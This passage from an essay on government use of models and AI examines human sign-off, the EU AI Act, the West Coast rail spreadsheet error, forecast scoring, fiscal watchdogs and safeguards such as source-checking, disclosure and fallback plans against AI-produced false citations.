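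A supplier cannot avoid the high-risk rules simply by adding a human reviewer, because the classification depends mainly on what the system is for. Austria's scoring of jobseekers would therefore probably be high-risk today, even though caseworkers were to make the final decision. The Act does not apply to systems used only for military or national security purposes.

The rules for high-risk systems also do not apply yet. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, gives 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14* gives the same dates for human oversight. The EU postponed the rules partly because the technical standards were late. The standards bodies published one in October 2026, on quality management, but most of the others remained unfinished. The Legal 500's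 *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that the new dates do not depend on the standards, so suppliers may have to provide for effective oversight before anyone has agreed how to measure it.

### Ben Green's case against sign-off

Ben Green, an American scholar of technology and government, thinks that rules of this kind can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 such policies, which rely on reviewers to recognise and correct an algorithm's mistakes. Green concluded from the research that people mostly cannot do this, because they follow bad advice, reject good advice, and may do both in ways that disadvantage particular groups. Having a reviewer still makes it easier for an agency to adopt an algorithm that it would otherwise have had to defend. If the algorithm then harms someone, the agency and the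 supplier can blame the reviewer.

Green proposes institutional oversight instead. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and give evidence that its reviewers can do what it expects of them. The public could then examine this justification, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval.

One reply to Green is that reviewers do better in some conditions than in others, as the Dutch school board experiments and the West Point cadets suggest. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz et al., 2024) sets out four such conditions: an overseer needs the power to change the outcome, access to the relevant information, enough self-control to do the job, and the right intentions. Green could accept all four but answer that an agency should have to prove they hold before it uses the system, which would leave the two sides disagreeing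 mostly about who bears the burden of proof.

His approval stage is easier to criticise. A legislature may approve a system it does not understand, and the public cannot examine a secret intelligence tool. The proposal also suits a system with one purpose, such as scoring jobseekers, much better than a general chatbot. An official may use a chatbot for a summary and a cost estimate on the same day, and nobody can hold a public vote on every use.

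Advocates of simulation like human sign-off because it lets a department keep the tool and costs little. Green's objection supports the critics' view, but a department could accept it and still keep its reviewers. It would stop counting their signatures as a safeguard until a test with planted errors showed that they catch enough of the errors.

### A rail contract worth less than it looked

Sign-off is especially unlikely to catch errors that the person signing cannot see. In August 2012 Britain's Department for Transport announced that FirstGroup would take over the trains on the West Coast main line from Virgin. FirstGroup had promised the government more money, much of it late in the contract, which increased the risk that it would run short of money and abandon the contract. To cover that risk, the department required bidders to arrange loan facilities from their parent companies, with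 larger facilities for riskier bids.

Officials calculated the size of the loans with a spreadsheet built for a different purpose. The spreadsheet gave amounts in constant prices, but officials read them as the actual sums due in later years. At 3% inflation, £100 million in 2012 prices is about £151 million in 2026 prices, so the mistake made the loans much too small. Sam Laidlaw's official inquiry estimated that they were understated by roughly half. Officials had also changed the loan amounts at their own discretion, which the competition's guidance did not allow.

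Committees had approved the choice of FirstGroup, but a committee that receives only a loan figure cannot tell whether it has been adjusted for inflation. Virgin took the government to court, and officials found the flaws while preparing the defence. The government cancelled the competition in October. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee later put the cost to taxpayers at £50 million at least.

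The government then asked Nicholas Macpherson, the most senior official at the Treasury, to review how departments checked their models. In his March 2013 report, he counted more than 500 "business critical" models, whose errors could cause serious financial, legal or reputational damage. He recommended that a named senior official answer for each model, that the amount of checking match the risk, and that departments publish lists of these models.

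The Treasury's Aqua Book, first published in 2015 and since revised, tells analysts to check that the calculations do what they intended and, separately, that the model suits the question. The West Coast spreadsheet failed on both counts. The revised guidance gives separate roles to the person who commissions the work, the analyst, an assurer who checks the analysis, and an approver who confirms that the checking was adequate. The assurer must be independent of the analyst, because people tend to miss their own mistakes. A colleague might be enough for a small calculation, but an expensive or irreversible decision may justify an outside firm.

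How many errors these rules have prevented is hard to show, since departments have little reason to announce mistakes they caught in time. The National Audit Office's *Financial modelling in government* (2022) found that departments had made progress but did not follow the guidance consistently. Some did not publish up-to-date lists of their critical models, and many were weak at analysing uncertainty. Macpherson's report was already six months old when the Treasury approved the outline case for the probation reform. Checking the formulas in that forecast would not have helped much if nobody was willing to question a 2% shortfall in work.

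### Changing the assumptions and scoring the results

An analyst can find out how much an assumption matters by changing it and running the model again, which modellers call sensitivity analysis. For example, if a council expects 10,000 people to be eligible for a payment, 60% of them to claim it, and each claimant to receive €1,000 on average, the expected cost is €6 million. If any one of these numbers is 20% lower, the cost falls to €4.8 million, and if it is 20% higher, the cost rises to €7.2 million. If all three are 20% lower, the cost is about €3.1 million, and if all three are 20% higher, it is about €10.4 million.

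Analysts who change only one number at a time can therefore seriously understate the risk. Vermeulen and de Jongh's test of World3 also depended on changing several constants together. The council's three numbers are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction unless the errors have a common cause. A recession, for example, could easily raise the number of eligible people, the share who claim and the average payment at once.

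Sensitivity analysis takes little extra work once a model exists, and both advocates and critics of simulation recommend it. But it tests only the numbers someone thought to change. It would not have revealed that the West Coast figures were in the wrong prices, and it cannot account for influences the model leaves out.

Scoring past forecasts can catch errors that nobody thought to look for. If an office gives probabilities, one simple method is the Brier score, which squares the difference between each probability and what happened, counted as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. The office's score is the average, and lower is better. Three offices might each forecast the same ten events, seven of which occur:

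| Probability the office gave every event | Average score |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.21 |
| 95% | 0.27 |

The office that always said 95% did worse than the one that always said 50%, even though the outcome it favoured happened in seven cases out of ten. A minister who had seen this record would know to discount that office's confidence.

Departments could publish such scores every year. Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) already publishes regular evaluations of its economic and budget forecasts, much as CBO does in the United States. Scoring works best for forecasts that can be checked against outcomes often. An office that knows it will be scored may avoid difficult questions, so someone outside it should choose some of the questions it answers.

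### Rivals and referees

Virgin's lawsuit made officials look for an error in the spreadsheet, though Virgin had not found one there. This supports King and Kraemer's view that opponents make modeling more honest. The two offices that questioned the savings in President Carter's welfare plan, CBO and the General Accounting Office, work for Congress and had no need to please the department that built the model.

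Software can make this kind of checking much cheaper. Stokel-Walker reports that a member of the public in Estonia used an AI tool to find mistakes in legislation, including one that let online casinos avoid about €2 million a month in tax. The Estonian prime minister now suggests that parliament should check bills with AI too. A person still had to confirm that the mistake was real, and we can't tell from one success how many false alarms the tool raised. But the check cost far less than CBO's million dollars for DRI's services.

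Countries that want a permanent check can create an independent fiscal institution, a public body that produces or examines budget figures without taking orders from the finance ministry. CBO is one of the oldest. In September 2022 the British government announced large tax cuts without publishing an OBR forecast. Investors sold government bonds, the Bank of England had to intervene, and the government soon abandoned most of the cuts. The missing forecast was only one cause of the sell-off, because investors could see that the cuts were large and would require borrowing. Parliament has since passed a law requiring the OBR to assess tax and spending measures on this scale.

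Since the election of 1986, the Netherlands Bureau for Economic Policy Analysis (CPB) has calculated how parties' election programmes would affect the budget, household incomes and employment. Parties choose whether to take part, and those that do submit plans detailed enough for the bureau to analyse. A party that promises lower taxes and more nurses has to explain where the money will come from, and voters can compare its figures with those of its rivals.

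Critics object that parties then design their programmes to do well in the bureau's models. For example, if a model includes teachers' salaries but leaves out the effect of better schooling on wages twenty years later, a party will find it easier to cut teachers than a wage subsidy that is predicted to create jobs. The parties are not cheating, and the bureau may have good reasons to leave out an effect it cannot estimate, but the omission narrows the range of proposals that parties put to voters.

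This is the critics' complaint about unquantified effects, applied to a whole election. The Netherlands has a partial remedy, since its environmental assessment agency has also analysed election programmes, using measures an economic model might miss. Parties that think the figures misrepresent them can also decline to take part, although rivals will then ask what they are hiding. The bureau probably does more good than harm as long as its models are open and it says clearly which effects it has left out. The critics would have a much better case if a law made its score decisive.

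### Rules for advice from language models

Nobody can check a language model line by line, so rules for its use focus on what officials do with its answers. *The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models* (Fourie, Manicom and de Villiers-Botha, 2026) proposes five principles for policymakers: control, rigour, accountability, fairness and transparency.

Control means that a department decides what to use the model for, chooses the model and the data deliberately, and keeps the ability to do the work without the model. Rigour means treating every answer as unverified until someone has checked it against the original sources. Accountability requires a named person to answer for each decision the model contributed to. Fairness requires officials to ask which people the model's training data are likely to under-represent, and to look for evidence about them elsewhere. Transparency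 requires officials to disclose where and how they used the model, in more detail when it supplied the substance than when it only corrected the grammar.

Following their own advice, Fourie and colleagues state that a language model helped them collect and combine sources, criticised parts of the paper and wrote the first draft of its summary table, and that they verified the claims themselves. They did not test whether the principles reduce errors. Green's objection also applies to the requirement for a named person, since an official can put her name to an answer she cannot check. Fourie and colleagues partly anticipate this objection by saying that accountability is possible only where control and rigour are already in place.

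None of the principles explicitly requires officials to keep their prompts and the answers. A department should add that requirement, because such records can settle who was responsible, as they did in the humanities grants case. They would also let an auditor see whether an official had reworded a question until she got the answer she wanted.

Official guidance in Britain and the United States covers some of the same issues. The *Artificial Intelligence Playbook for the UK Government* (2025) tells officials to understand the limits of AI and to keep meaningful human control at the right stages. Central departments must also publish a record of any algorithmic tool that significantly influences decisions affecting the public. This rule could cover a policy simulation, so it is broader in this respect than the EU's list. Compliance was poor at first. The Public Accounts Committee counted only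 33 published records in January 2025.

In the United States, White House memorandum M-25-21 of April 2025 requires agencies to test "high-impact" AI before they use it, train its operators and maintain human oversight. AI is high-impact when its output is a principal basis for a decision that significantly affects people's rights or safety. Officials could argue that a summary of evidence for a new regulation falls below this threshold. The memorandum also excludes national security systems, which presumably include the system that holds classified intelligence about ships.

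American officials who skip the checks can still lose in court. The Department of Transportation plans to use Google's Gemini to draft supporting text for new rules. Philip Wallach of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, told Stokel-Walker that a judge can strike down a rule if the agency did not follow the required procedures. That risk gives agencies a good reason to check their drafts, though a court may not rule until years after a regulation takes effect.

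### Disclosure and contracts

When officials don't disclose how they used AI, readers have to guess. In May 2025 the Trump administration published a report on children's health that cited studies that did not exist. According to iAfrica, The Washington Post found a marker in some of the web addresses that often indicates the use of ChatGPT. The White House blamed "formatting issues" and released a corrected version within hours. A sentence about how officials had used AI might have persuaded a colleague to look up the references before publication.

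If every document carries the same notice that AI may have assisted its authors, readers will soon ignore it. Specific notes are more useful because they show readers what to check. For example, a note could state that a chatbot identified the cargo in paragraph three and that nobody has yet compared this with the manifest.

Departments can extend these duties to consultants through their contracts. iAfrica reports that the Canadian government changed its tender documents after Deloitte's report for Newfoundland and Labrador was found to contain false citations. Bidders must now disclose all intended uses of AI, and the government may assess the risks before or after it awards the contract. The government could also ask for copies of the cited sources, which an honest consultant should be able to supply within a day.

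Contracts with AI companies need different terms, which should give the department notice before the company changes or withdraws a model and let it take its data and test results to a competitor. Another White House memorandum of April 2025, M-25-22, directs agencies to guard against becoming locked in to one supplier. But a department needs someone who can negotiate such terms and tell whether the supplier has kept to them. Computer Weekly's *How to make AI work for Britain*, an extract from a book by Alan Brown, recommends that each organisation that spends significantly on AI have a small group with the technical knowledge to question suppliers and the authority to refuse them. Brown also wants departments to buy common tools together while keeping several suppliers in business, but one large joint contract may drive the smaller suppliers out.

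### Keeping a way to work without the system

The United States government had difficulty changing AI suppliers in 2026. The Wall Street Journal's *U.S. Strikes in Middle East Use Anthropic, Hours After Trump Ban* (2026) reports that American forces attacked Iran with the help of Anthropic's AI tools within hours of President Trump declaring that the government would stop using them. This does not prove that the commanders needed the tools, since no large organisation can replace its software within hours. But a few days later Euronews (2026) still described the Pentagon's move away from Anthropic's Claude as a "challenging transition".

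A second supplier helps when a model is withdrawn only if the department has already tested the replacement on its own work. A team might keep 200 past questions with expert-checked answers and run them through both models whenever either company releases a new version. The second model can also check the first. If each misreads 5% of documents independently, both will misread only 0.25% of them. But language models learn from much of the same text and may well make the same mistakes, and their agreement would then be weak evidence that they are right.

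Staff need regular practice to keep up their skills. If a chatbot saves an analyst two hours on each of ten briefings a month, writing one of the ten without it takes her two more hours and leaves 90% of the saving. The department could have a senior colleague grade all ten without knowing which one she wrote alone. If her unaided work gets worse over a year, that is evidence that she is losing the skill. New analysts should write more of their briefings unaided, because they are still learning the subject.

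Finally, the department has to test its fallback before it needs it. When criminals attacked the computers of Ireland's health service in May 2021, hospitals returned to paper records and cancelled many appointments. They could keep working because enough staff still knew how to treat patients without the computers. The department should run its first test by switching off its chatbots in a quiet month, and repeat the test when many of the experienced staff have left.

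These measures respond to the critics' fear of dependence. They are the hardest to defend in a budget because they use staff time every month to prevent a problem that may not appear for years. Advocates of simulation also have a reason to support them, since ministers who know they can leave a supplier are better placed to use its products widely.

### Two failures put through the checks

The American intelligence report about the Chinese ship and South Africa's draft AI policy both apparently included false statements from AI that nobody had compared with the sources. The table gives estimates of what each check would have done. The times are rough guesses, and nobody outside the military knows exactly what evidence the analyst had.

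| Check | Chinese ship report | South African policy | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A second person approves the finished text | Probably would not have stopped it | Did not stop it | Under an hour for the report, a day for the policy |
| Someone compares the text with its sources | Very likely | Yes | About an hour for the manifest, five and a half hours for all 67 references |
| The text states which parts came from AI | Possibly, by prompting an earlier check | Possibly | A few minutes |
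| The office tests the chatbot beforehand | Possibly, if it tests cargo manifests | Unlikely | Several days, once |
| An independent analyst or outsider examines the question | Likely | Yes, but only after publication | A few hours for the ship, weeks for the policy |
| A second language model repeats the work | Uncertain | Likely, if it can search for the references | Minutes |
| Staff practise working without AI | Only if the analyst then reads the manifest unaided | Only indirectly | A few hours a month |

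The South African ministry already had staff responsible for quality assurance, so another sign-off would have added little. One person could have looked up every reference in less than a day, at five minutes each. Instead, outsiders found the false references after the document was public, and the minister had to withdraw the whole policy. The ministry lost time and credibility. Chiara Gallese, a researcher in AI law, made a similar complaint about the EU cybersecurity agency's false footnotes, saying that the agency had "no mandatory verification step", according to iAfrica.

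A second signature would probably not have stopped the ship report either, because it looked to commanders like any other document. According to The Maritime Executive, officials discovered that AI had produced its contents only when they examined it more closely. With a disclosure on the first page, they could have started that examination before any aircraft took off.

Military officers may object that they cannot wait. An hour is a small delay when sending aircraft and a boarding party to a cargo ship, which covers about 28 kilometres in that time at 15 knots. It would be far too long for a Patriot battery crew with an aircraft approaching. That crew needs a system that has been thoroughly tested beforehand and clear rules about when to let it fire.

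Checking a report against its sources also cannot show that the sources are wrong. American officials learned the truth about the *Yinhe*'s cargo only when inspectors opened the containers.
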